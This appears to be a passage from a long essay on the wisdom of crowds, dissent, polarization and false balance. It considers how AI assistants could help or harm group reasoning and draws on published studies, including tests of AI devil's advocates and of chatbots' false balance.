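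Whether the group's error or individual error matters more depends on how people use their guesses. The council will build one car park, so it should care about the group's error. Patients who ask how long to rest a sprained ankle each act on their own answer, so for them the fall in individual error from 450 to 162.5 is a gain.

### Why a thousand judges may be worth ten

Errors cancel only to the extent that people make different ones. Suppose n people make guesses that are right on average, and the error of a single guess has variance s². If their errors are independent, the variance of the group's average is s² ÷ n. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of r, it is

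s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The group is therefore as accurate as a smaller group of independent judges, whose number is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.1, a thousand judges are equivalent to 1,000 ÷ 100.9, or about 10, independent judges. A million would also be equivalent to about 10, because the number can never exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation. A correlation of 0.1 could arise if the same misleading news report caused a tenth of the variance in everyone's errors. Adding people averages out their individual errors but does not reduce the shared one. Halving the correlation would make the thousand judges equivalent to about 20, which adding people could not do.

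Majority votes also become less reliable when voters make the same errors. If 1,001 voters each have a 60 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is almost certain to be right. If they all instead adopt the answer of an assistant that is right 80 percent of the time, each voter is more likely to be right, but the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time. AI models tend to give similar answers, and this is a concern even when those answers are usually right.

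People can end up sharing an error without anyone reasoning badly. In his review *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), the philosopher Kevin Zollman describes a game in which people take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. Each person hears the earlier announcements but doesn't see the earlier draws. Suppose the first three people say red, and the fourth draws two blue marbles and one red. She knows that the first person drew at least two reds, which is enough to cancel her own evidence, and the other announcements add slightly more evidence for red. She therefore says red, so the group never learns that she drew mostly blue, and everyone after her reasons the same way.

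Groups in laboratory experiments waste information in much the same way. They sometimes do better when a player ignores the others and announces a guess based only on the marbles she drew, because this gives later players new evidence.

### Scientists who agree too soon

In the marble game, people would do better if they shared all their evidence. But Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), shows that sharing everything can go wrong when people have to act on an idea to learn more about it.

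He imagines four medical researchers who can use an old treatment, whose success rate they know, or a new one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. Each uses the treatment that seems more promising, so only the last two try the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both researchers who try it get mildly discouraging results. Such results have a 40 percent chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and 60 percent if it is worse.

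If all four share their results, even the most optimistic researcher lowers her estimate from 66 to 46 percent. Nobody tries the new treatment again, so the group never discovers its mistake. If she had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen only to about 56 percent, and she would have run another trial. The chance of two discouraging results in a row is 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4), or about one in six.

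Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten scientists. Groups whose members saw only their two neighbours' results settled on the better treatment more often than groups whose members saw everyone's, but took much longer. An assistant that told every researcher which approach currently looked best could have the same effect as full sharing: the group would settle faster, but on the better approach less often.

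*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that this advantage of limited sharing appears only in a narrow range of cases. Zollman had given the two treatments success rates of 50 and 50.1 percent. With ten scientists who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 percent. Larger groups also had less to gain from limited sharing. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, groups settled on the better treatment in 99.12 percent of simulations with full sharing and in all of them with limited sharing. But limited sharing took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for full sharing.

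Limited sharing therefore helps mainly when the group is small, the data are scarce and the options are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it is strange to withhold data under these conditions. Scientists could instead demand more evidence before abandoning a theory, or some could keep testing the less popular option while everyone shared results.

Real examples of the problem are also hard to find. Philosophers often cite peptic ulcers. Doctors blamed them mainly on stomach acid for decades before Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed in the 1980s that a bacterium was the major cause. On the usual account, scientists gave up the bacterial theory because of a large 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer, who found no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. His method was unsuitable for detecting them.

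Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language research from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that scientists had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others couldn't reproduce their results. The case still shows that a scientific community can neglect a correct idea for a long time, but not that too much communication caused the neglect.

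For all the models they discuss, Rosenstock and colleagues still agree with Zollman that a group needs some members to hold different beliefs for a while if it is to find the better option reliably. They dispute only that cutting communication is a good way to maintain these differences.

### Whether diversity beats ability

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page proved a theorem that people often summarise as "diversity trumps ability". It concerns people who take turns improving a solution, each starting where the last one got stuck. It assumes that no single person always reaches the best solution, and that for every solution except the best, somebody can improve on it. If the pool of candidates and the groups drawn from it are large enough, a group chosen at random will almost certainly outperform an equally large group of the best individual problem solvers.

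In a simple example, a clinic has four possible schedules, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. A nurse can improve the 1-point or 2-point schedule to the 3-point one, but no further. A receptionist can improve only the 3-point schedule, turning it into the 4-point one. Starting from a random schedule, the nurse alone averages 3.25 points and the receptionist alone averages 2.75. Two nurses who think alike still average 3.25, but the nurse and the receptionist together always reach 4.

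The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem has almost no content. As the pool of candidates grows, it includes more copies of the single best problem solver, until they fill the group of top performers. The theorem then compares many copies of one person, who is assumed to get stuck sometimes, with a group that is assumed to always find a way forward. The result follows immediately from these assumptions, but real experts aren't copies of one another.

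The clinic example could still happen, but Thompson's objection removes any reason to expect it in general. Zollman concludes in a 2025 review that variety helps when a problem has many tempting dead ends, and makes little difference when any sensible method would find the answer. The theorem also assumes that everybody scores solutions the same way. If the nurse wants shorter waits for patients and the receptionist wants shorter shifts, each may undo the other's improvements. Political opponents often have different goals in this way.

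### What happens when people see one another's guesses

Lorenz and colleagues tested whether people lose the benefit of independent errors when they learn what others think. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds they saw the group's average guess, everyone's guesses, or no information about the others' guesses.

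Seeing other people's guesses made the students' answers much more alike but didn't significantly reduce the group's error. Page's identity implies that the average student became more accurate, so each had a good reason to take the others into account. But anyone relying on the group for advice was worse off, because the guesses now clustered so tightly that the truth often lay near the edge of their range, and the students were more confident. The damage was smaller on easier questions.

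The crowd's average guess was close to the true figure only if Lorenz and colleagues used the right kind of average. Most guesses were too low and a few were far too high, so the ordinary average for Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. They used the geometric mean, which gives very high guesses less weight, and got 132.

Later researchers found that social influence can also improve a group's guesses. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) asked people in online networks to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal. Estimates improved in decentralised networks, where everyone had equal influence, but could get worse in centralised ones, where many people saw the guesses of one central member. The estimates improved because people with more accurate guesses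 tended to revise them less.

If all four council members move halfway toward their average guess of 55, the average stays at 55 and is no more accurate. If the member who guessed 40, the closest to the truth, keeps that guess while the other three move halfway toward 55, the average falls to about 53 and its squared error falls from 25 to about 10. But if the others all move halfway toward the member who guessed 80, the average rises to 67.5.

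These results don't contradict those from Zurich. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2012 modelling paper, argues that the effect of influence depends on how varied and how accurate the initial guesses are. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) argues that it also depends on who influences whom. A widely used assistant is like the central member of a very large network. Following it could help if it is more accurate than the member who guessed 80, but when it is wrong, it misleads everyone who consults it.

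### Politically mixed editors on Wikipedia

Guessing quantities is very different from arguing about politics. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied a closer case, more than 200,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics from how much text that person had added to articles about American conservatism and liberalism. This measure is rough, and its correlation with the party editors named in a small survey was only 0.35. They measured how widely the politics of each article's editors varied, and used software to rate the article's quality.

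Articles with more politically varied editors tended to be better, even after the researchers accounted for length, number of edits, number of editors and editors' experience. The relationship was strongest for political articles, but it also appeared for articles on social issues and science. Articles whose editors leaned to one side on average tended to be worse.

Each Wikipedia article has a "talk page" where editors argue about changes. The most varied third of teams discussed a slightly narrower range of topics than the least varied third, but used a vocabulary about 23 percent more diverse. They also argued at greater length and with less abuse, and more often appealed to Wikipedia's rules, such as those requiring a neutral point of view and forbidding original research. One editor recalled an intense conflict over a page related to homosexuality but admitted that it had improved the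 article.

This is evidence that political opponents can work well together, but it doesn't show that mixing them improves the work. The editors chose which articles to edit, and those willing to work with opponents may be unusually patient. The software that scored article quality was trained on ratings by Wikipedia editors and used only features of the text, so a thorough, well-organised article could score highly and still contain errors.

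For disagreement to help, a group also seems to need rules and a reasonable balance of numbers between the sides. Wikipedia editors who tried on their own to correct an article controlled by a like-minded group described bitter conflicts that often ended in bans. James Evans, one of the researchers, told UChicago News that without such rules he would expect shorter conversations, less collaboration and lower quality (*Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*). Wikipedia also gives opponents a reason to cooperate, because each subject has only one article and neither side can publish its own version.

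### Which disagreement is worth protecting

These arguments support variety in what people know, how they reason and what they are willing to try, as long as people share what they find. Polarization is a poor measure of that variety. If members of two parties repeat what their leaders say, opinion variance may be high, but the country has only about two independent judgements, no matter how many voters it has. An assistant that helped members of each party think for themselves could both reduce issue polarization and increase useful disagreement.

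The formulas also apply only to questions with a right answer. They can help a country estimate how many people a new immigration rule would admit, but not decide how many it should admit. Averaging people's answers to the second question just produces another midpoint target. Disagreement about values can still be useful for Mill's second reason, because each side may notice interests the other has missed.

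These results don't depend on people disliking one another, and distrust can stop a group from learning. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) presents a variant of Zollman's model in which scientists treat evidence as less certain when it comes from colleagues whose beliefs differ from their own. This can split the community into lasting camps, one of which stays wrong. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) reports that discounting evidence from neighbours delays agreement on the truth in similar models.

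Scientists can keep testing an unpopular idea without distrusting anyone. Like limited sharing, distrust could prevent everyone from abandoning an idea at once, and Zollman's 2025 review describes models in which it helps a community if some groups ignore others. But Zollman also warns that such methods slow learning and can polarize the community. More abusive discussions on Wikipedia also tended to be shorter. Mill thought abuse did the most damage when it came from the majority, because it frightened people out of voicing unpopular opinions, although he didn't want the law to forbid it.

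The value of disagreement in correcting errors is also little reason to preserve refuted claims. If a fifth council member insists that the library needs 500 parking spaces, the variance of the guesses rises from 425 to about 32,000, but the group's squared error also rises, from 25 to 8,836. Variance helps only when it comes from errors that offset one another. In the models of science, disagreement is useful until the evidence is clear, after which it wastes effort.

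Mill accepted that the number of undisputed truths would grow as knowledge advanced. He regretted only that people would lose the practice of defending them, and he wanted teachers to find a substitute for it. An AI assistant could help by explaining why people believed a refuted claim and what evidence counted against it, without suggesting that the claim is still plausible. It should also be able to explain what new evidence would reopen the question, since the bacterial theory of ulcers seemed refuted for decades before it was confirmed.

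## Minority dissent and political conflict

Mill's argument and the formal models both assume that people take some notice of those who disagree with them. Psychologists have tested whether they do, and whether the dissenter's sincerity matters. If it does, a group can't get the same benefit by asking an AI to object.

Dissent is voiced disagreement with a majority. Suppose a town committee is about to close a street to cars. One member privately disagrees because the closure would make it harder for her father to reach his clinic, but she votes yes to avoid a scene, so the committee learns nothing from her disagreement. Another member is a contrarian who opposes every proposal. The committee learns little from his objection, because he would have objected just as firmly to keeping the street open.

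### How a minority affects other people's thinking

Macmillan's *Minority Influence* describes the best-known experiment on dissent, run in 1969 by the psychologist Serge Moscovici and two colleagues. Groups of six named the colours of slides in various shades of blue, but two members of each group were secretly working for the researchers. When these two called every slide green, the other four answered "green" 8.42 percent of the time, according to *Exposure to Dissent and Recall of Information* (Nemeth, Mayseless and colleagues, 1990). When the two said "green" only two-thirds of the time, they had no influence.

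The dissenters were wrong, so the experiment shows that a consistent minority can influence people, but not that it should. Moscovici argued that minorities change what people privately think, while majorities mostly get them to agree in public. To test this, Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) asked people what colour they saw on a white screen after each slide disappeared. Green leaves a different afterimage from blue, so the answers might reveal what people had seen. The reported afterimages shifted when participants were told that "green" was a minority view.

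Other researchers failed to replicate this result. *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm* found shifts whether the odd answer came from a minority or a majority. This fits the simpler explanation that people look harder at a slide when someone names the wrong colour. There is little reason to think that minorities have a special power over perception.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth made a different claim, that minority dissent leads people to consider a problem from more angles even when the dissenter is wrong. In one experiment, she and a colleague showed people strings of letters such as "tNOWap" and asked for the first three-letter word they noticed. Everyone said "NOW". They then learned that others had read the letters backward and seen "WON". People who thought only a minority had done so searched forward, backward and in mixed orders, and found more words.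 People who thought a majority had done so mostly searched backward, and found no more words than people who had heard nothing about the others.

In the 1990 memory experiment, 66 students listened to lists of words and named the first category they noticed, which was fruit. After each of three lists, some heard that one person in their group of four had noticed birds first. These students later recalled 60 percent of the words, compared with 48 percent in the control group. Students who heard that three of the four had noticed birds first recalled 39 percent. Hearing about the difference just once had no significant effect.

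These experiments are small, with about 13 students in each condition of the memory test, and little is at stake socially in a disagreement over whether birds come before fruit. In *Group-level integrative complexity*, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues used a task closer to real decisions, with 12 groups of four students in each condition. Dissent led groups to distinguish more perspectives, but it was a separate exercise, in which they went back over the discussion step by step, that helped them combine those perspectives.

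### Sincere dissent and role-play

To get the benefits of dissent without the quarrels, groups often appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the preferred option. Nemeth describes two experiments on this technique in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first experiment, participants who all favoured a low sum discussed by computer how much money an injured person should receive. The other members' messages were scripted, and one member argued for a high sum. The arguments were identical for everyone, but some participants believed that this member was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter then listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly listed thoughts in favour of their own position.

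*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that one advocate believed what she was arguing and that another believed the opposite, but didn't know what the third believed. Only the sincere dissenter led people to think of more solutions to a management problem. The advocate who believed her own arguments followed the same script as the sincere dissenter but did no better than the other two advocates.

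One explanation, from Nemeth in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending, because you can't change her mind and she risks nothing by disagreeing with you. But *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which devil's advocates improved decisions.

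### AI devil's advocates

An AI told to oppose the majority may raise a good argument, but its objection doesn't show that anybody disagrees, because it would have argued the reverse if the group had leaned the other way. Unlike an employee, though, it can't lose a promotion for speaking up. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) adds that people assigned to oppose the majority often argue weakly for points they don't believe, and that constant opposition strains a team.

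Chiang and colleagues tested an AI devil's advocate with 350 people in 120 small groups. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with advice from a separate, flawed computer model. A chatbot built on GPT-3.5 argued against either the model's advice or the group's majority, sometimes only at the start of the discussion and sometimes throughout.

Of the four chatbot versions tested, only the one that kept challenging the model's advice significantly improved accuracy, by about 0.14 standard deviations. This result was close to the threshold for significance and, with four versions tested, may be due to chance. Challenging the majority, as a dissenter does, had no significant effect. The groups that did best thought they had done worst and rated their teammates' contributions low.

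Newer models have produced a more encouraging result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had information that the others lacked, and each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by pooling their information. GPT-5, which couldn't see the candidates' ratings, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too soon. With its help, 56.5 percent of groups unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6 percent without it.

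The experiment can't show how much the devil's advocacy contributed, since the summaries and prompts may have produced most of the effect. The task also had a right answer, which many political questions don't. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three divided real money among charities, a task with no correct answer, and AI facilitation brought no significant improvement.

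### Whether AI dissent protects human dissenters

For *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 Koreans into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". They told the juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation, so the juniors had something to lose by disagreeing. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bold one.

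Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own so the seniors couldn't tell whose views they were reading.

| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's views |
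|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The AI's own counterarguments made juniors feel less alone. Having the AI relay the juniors' views made things worse, although it was meant to protect them further. Seniors often disregarded the AI's messages, and one explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The juniors knew that the views being ignored were their own, and they couldn't reply in their own name without revealing that the relayed views were theirs.

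The sizes of these differences are uncertain because each version had only 12 juniors and the researchers had assigned the opinions. But neither version gave juniors much power, since about 80 percent of decisions still matched the seniors' preferences. A junior in a related experiment, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), concluded that if the outcome is the same either way, the group might as well save its energy and decide without AI.

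Seniors also noticed that the AI's position shifted with the group's consensus, which made it less credible. Inconsistent dissenters in the blue-slide experiment likewise had no influence. A developer could give the AI a stable position, but people may discount it anyway. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people were less willing to adopt a partner's wording if they thought the partner was an AI, although this reluctance weakened in groups with many AI members.

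Hiding the AI's identity might keep a group from discounting its dissent. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), contrarian AI teammates led groups to connect their claims more closely to evidence. But a group that mistakes the AI for a human dissenter misjudges what its own members think, and those members may doubt the next real dissenter.

*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) concludes from the Korean experiment that designers should put authenticity before anonymity. That seems right when speaking up is merely awkward, but when it could get someone fired, a disguised message that people may ignore is still better than silence. Either way, an AI can help more by asking whether anyone has an objection than by supplying one itself. These experiments each lasted a single session, so they can't show whether people would stop objecting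 once they got used to an AI doing it for them.

### The political case for conflict

The case for dissent so far has been that it helps groups think. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe defends conflict for a different reason. In her view, people in a democracy have opposed interests and unequal power, and reasoning cannot bring them all to agree. She argues that any consensus therefore leaves someone out, and that calling it reasonable hides that one side has won.

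Mouffe wants political conflict to be between adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them, rather than between enemies, who try to destroy each other. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these require. She argues that if the main parties all move to the centre, people who lose from the centre's policies have no one to vote for and may turn to movements that treat opponents as enemies. On this account, lowering issue polarization could eventually raise affective polarization.

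That prediction can be tested, and extremist parties also grow for other reasons, such as recessions. But Mouffe's main point doesn't depend on it. If a landlord and a tenant want different rents, a statement both can sign doesn't give either of them more money.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han apply a related argument to AI. They object that researchers have concentrated on deliberation among individuals who meet briefly and set their interests aside. They argue that democracy depends more on lasting publics, such as unions, churches and parties, whose members recognize that they share a problem and organize to solve it. Members of such groups learn to bargain because they will need one another again. Parties that lose an election accept the result because they may win the next one.

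The main example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres, Black barbershops and childcare workers. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some of its members were furious and others approved. The coalition could have split, but its leaders had met regularly for years and negotiated a way to stay together. The next year, they helped pass a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a one-vote majority.

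ISAIAH's members could work together on other issues without agreeing about abortion as long as they trusted one another enough, so a consensus statement on abortion would not have held the group together. An assistant that gives a thousand tenants good individual advice doesn't build that kind of trust, because the tenants never meet one another. Farrell and Han don't reject tools such as the Habermas Machine, but they want researchers to ask whether AI strengthens or weakens groups like ISAIAH. They also accept that lasting publics can be dangerous, as when civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis rise.

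### Abolitionists and Know Nothings

American abolitionists in the 1830s demanded an immediate end to slavery, and most white Americans, in both North and South, considered them dangerous fanatics. The editor William Lloyd Garrison announced that he did not wish to write about slavery with moderation. A Boston mob dragged him through the streets in 1835, and two years later a mob in Illinois killed another antislavery editor, Elijah Lovejoy. For eight years, the House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery, partly to keep the peace.

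An assistant built to reduce polarization would have worked against the American abolitionists. Steering people toward the midpoint of opinion would have favoured keeping slavery where it already existed. A tool that softened messages would have removed the anger from William Lloyd Garrison's writing, and a consensus statement drafted for US voters would have left out nearly all enslaved people, who numbered about four million by 1860.

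The conflict over slavery led to the Civil War, which killed more than 600,000 people. Britain ended slavery in most of its colonies without a war by paying the slaveholders. But British abolitionists had also spent decades dividing opinion, and when Abraham Lincoln proposed a similar payment in Delaware, which had fewer than 2,000 enslaved people, the state's politicians rejected it.

The Know Nothings also divided the United States in the 1850s. They believed that Catholic immigrants would obey the Pope rather than the Constitution, and they wanted to keep Catholics out of public office and make immigrants wait 21 years for citizenship. They won several governorships and dozens of seats in Congress. In 1855, anti-Catholic mobs in Louisville killed at least 22 people. Few historians would now defend the Know Nothings' cause.

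Both movements were passionate, warned of a conspiracy against the republic, and helped to break up the old party system. Some people supported both. For example, the Know Nothings who controlled the Massachusetts legislature banned racial segregation in the state's schools. A measure of polarization would not have distinguished the good cause from the bad one.

Mouffe's distinction between adversaries and enemies works only a little better. The Know Nothings denied Catholics an equal place in politics, so they count as enemies. But Garrison publicly burned a copy of the Constitution, so a rule that protected only people loyal to shared institutions might have excluded him too.

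### If nobody can tell in advance

A defender of depolarization could reply that we admire the abolitionists only in hindsight. At the time, nobody could be sure which movement later generations would honour, and for every dissenter like Garrison there may be several whose causes are misguided. The defender could therefore ask why a developer should give divisive movements the benefit of the doubt.

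But the same uncertainty is also a reason not to suppress movements, as Mill argued about opinions. Opponents can still answer a bad movement if an assistant lets it argue its case, but if the assistant quiets a good one, the people it would have helped may never find out. This is a reason to leave arguments open, but not to tolerate violence, because nobody can reverse the deaths it causes, as in Louisville.

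People in the nineteenth century also had some evidence to judge by. In 1839, the abolitionist Theodore Weld published a book of evidence about slavery that anyone could check. Much of it came from Southern newspapers, including advertisements in which slaveholders identified runaways by their scars. Maria Monk's account of murders in a Montreal convent was a bestseller among anti-Catholics, but a Protestant editor inspected the convent in 1836 and found that it didn't match her description.

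An assistant can check evidence without first deciding which movement deserves to win. Good causes attract false stories too, and checking evidence wouldn't have settled whether slavery was wrong. An assistant can tell an activist that a story is false and still help her state her demand without softening it. It can also point out who would lose out under a proposed compromise, especially if they have no part in the discussion. And when only one person objects to a plan, it can help her find others with the same problem so they can object together next time.

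## False balance and asymmetric polarization

An assistant that checks evidence will sometimes find that one side of a dispute is mostly right. If its developers also want it to steer people toward the middle, it can't always do that and follow the evidence. Critics of such steering argue that an assistant misinforms people if it seeks a point between a supported claim and an unsupported one. They also argue that when one camp moves further than the other, the middle moves with it, so aiming for the middle rewards that camp. The two objections are independent, since a camp can be wrong without having moved, or can move a long way because it was right.

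### Balance between unequal claims

False balance is presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one. If trials find that a herbal remedy cures nobody and its seller says it cures 60 patients in 100, an assistant that averaged the two claims would say it cures 30, which no evidence supports. An assistant is more likely to give each claim a paragraph and leave the reader to average them.

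The idea of false balance became well known through *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), which sampled 636 of the 3,543 news articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that covered whether humans were contributing to the warming, 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that they were and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it. Another 35 percent reported both views but emphasised the human contribution, which was closest to what climate scientists were saying. Boykoff and Boykoff don't blame partisan reporters. A journalist who lacks the time or training to check a claim can make an article look fair by quoting someone on each side.

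This shows what the papers printed, not what their readers came to believe. One critic pointed out in *The Media and Climate Change* (Inkstain, 2005) that surveys had repeatedly found that Americans accepted the scientific consensus despite such coverage.

Later experiments tested the effect on readers directly. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed 393 Americans one of four statements about economics, along with the exact percentages of a panel of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. They knew the comments had been chosen this way, so the comments told them nothing more about how many economists held each view. Yet when most of the panel accepted a statement, participants who read the comments perceived less agreement among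 the economists and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference when the panel was divided.

Readers were misled even when they saw the percentages, whether before or after the comments. An assistant that writes "most experts agree" above two paragraphs of equal length may therefore still mislead people. Imundo (2021) similarly found that contrarian views on climate change lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the consensus view appeared beside them and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. People who can't judge the evidence usually have good reason to treat a reported dispute between experts as a sign that the question is open.

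The usual remedy is to give each position weight in proportion to its evidence, as *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* recommends for public discussions. Warnings may also help. In an experiment in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, falsely balanced articles lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, but not among people who had first read an explanation of how such articles mislead. Information about the consensus gave the best protection, which is hard to reconcile with Koehler's result. Koehler's participants saw only a table of figures, so perhaps a number works better when someone explains why it matters.

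### Whether AI assistants give false balance

In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested whether three small open-weight models would retreat into false balance when a user doubted settled science, as a sycophantic assistant might. Cheon asked the models about climate change, vaccines and evolution, varied how much doubt the user expressed, and collected 135,000 answers, each to a standalone question.

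None of the models shifted to false balance. On climate change, Llama used about three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical as when the user was neutral. Qwen became somewhat more assertive in a softer tone, and Mistral hardly changed. Cheon found little trace of the user's scepticism in Mistral's internal activity, so the model's steadiness may reflect a failure to detect that scepticism rather than a strength.

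The results were less reassuring on other topics and in longer conversations. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker when the user was sceptical. Over five rounds of growing pressure about climate change, it corrected myths more firmly but stated the underlying facts less firmly. The experiment is better evidence that single-question tests can miss a problem than of how common the problem is now, because the models tested are much weaker than the leading assistants of 2026.

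Researchers auditing health advice put 50 questions to each of five popular chatbots in February 2025 and judged half of the 250 answers problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. They looked for other faults besides false balance and wrote the questions to provoke mistakes, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users receive falsely balanced advice. One relevant example is that chatbots asked for options better than chemotherapy often gave a brief warning and then listed herbal medicine, acupuncture and special diets, as Particle.news' *Audit Finds Health Chatbots Frequently Mislead on Medical Advice* reports.

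Cheon's sceptical users disputed the science, which gave the models claims to rebut. The chemotherapy question was only a request for a list of better options, and it presupposed that they existed. An assistant could pass a test with argumentative users and still give false balance to someone who asks politely for alternatives.

An answer can avoid false balance and still be inaccurate. Radio Free (2025) describes tests in which the campaign group Global Witness asked ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok about climate change. Grok's answers referred to people attending the COP30 climate talks as "globalist parasites".

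### The moving midpoint

The objection about movement applies even when no facts are in dispute. If two camps are at 3 and 5 on a seven-point scale, the midpoint is 4, and an assistant that steers people toward the midpoint leaves those at 4 alone. If the second camp then moves to 7, the midpoint becomes 5. The assistant now urges people at 4 to move to 5, the second camp's original position, and urges the first camp to move two points instead of one, though neither group has changed its views.

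An assistant that tries to reduce polarization by arguing for the midpoint between two camps gives each camp a reason to take a more extreme position, because every step a camp takes moves the midpoint half a step in the same direction. If one camp wants 3 and the other wants 5, the second can get the assistant to argue for 5 by demanding 7. If the first then moves to 1, the midpoint returns to 4, but the camps are now six points apart instead of two.

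A fixed target avoids this problem, but someone has to choose it. Walter's target for Ukraine was current policy, which a government can change. Developers could instead use the centre of opinion in some earlier year, but an assistant that used US opinion from 1958 would treat approval of interracial marriage as extreme.

A camp that has moved isn't necessarily wrong. It may have learned something, or its earlier position may have been mistaken. The example counts against using the midpoint as a target, whichever camp is right.

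### Which side has moved further in the United States

Polarization is asymmetric when one side has moved further from its earlier position than the other. Whether this has happened in the United States depends on whom researchers measure.

The usual evidence for politicians comes from DW-NOMINATE, which places members of Congress on a scale from about −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) according to how similarly they vote. Between the early 1970s and the early 2020s, the average House Republican moved about a quarter of a point to the right on this scale, while the average House Democrat moved less than a tenth of a point to the left.

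However, the scores are better treated as evidence about voting patterns than as a direct measure of how extreme each party's policies are. *Why are U.S. Parties So Polarized?* (2020) points out that they compare legislators' voting records across many bills and don't measure positions on any particular issue. If both parties came to accept a policy and stopped voting on it, the scores might not change. *Party Polarization in Congress* (2009) adds that the method allows each legislator to move in only one direction over time, so it would miss someone who moved right and then back. Party leaders also influence the scores by deciding which bills reach a vote.

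The starting year also affects how much movement a comparison shows. *An affinity based opinion dynamics model* (2025) uses the scores from 1868 to 2022, a period in which the parties repeatedly moved apart and came back together. A comparison that starts when they were close will show more movement than one that starts when they were already far apart.

Voters show a different pattern, in which the left has moved more than the right. Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, used an algorithm to group Americans by their answers to policy questions rather than by party. The distance between the left and right groups grew by 64 percent between the late 1980s and 2024, almost entirely after 2008, according to SocPortal's *How and when political polarisation increased in the US*. UNN's *Political divide in the US sharply increased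 after 2008* reports that the left group was 31.5 percent more socially liberal in 2024 than in 1988, while the right group was only 2.8 percent more conservative.

A conservative may say this result shows that the left has become radical, and a liberal may reply that the right has refused to change with the times. Lee de-Wit, one of the researchers, said in a statement quoted by The Debrief that sentiment varies by topic but that the public has moved left on many issues.

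Some researchers, including Kenworthy, attribute the divide among voters to partisan sorting instead. Some measures of polarization can also hide a change on one side. *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025) finds that the variance of American voters' opinions fell even as polarization around right-of-centre positions rose, because polarization around left-of-centre positions fell.

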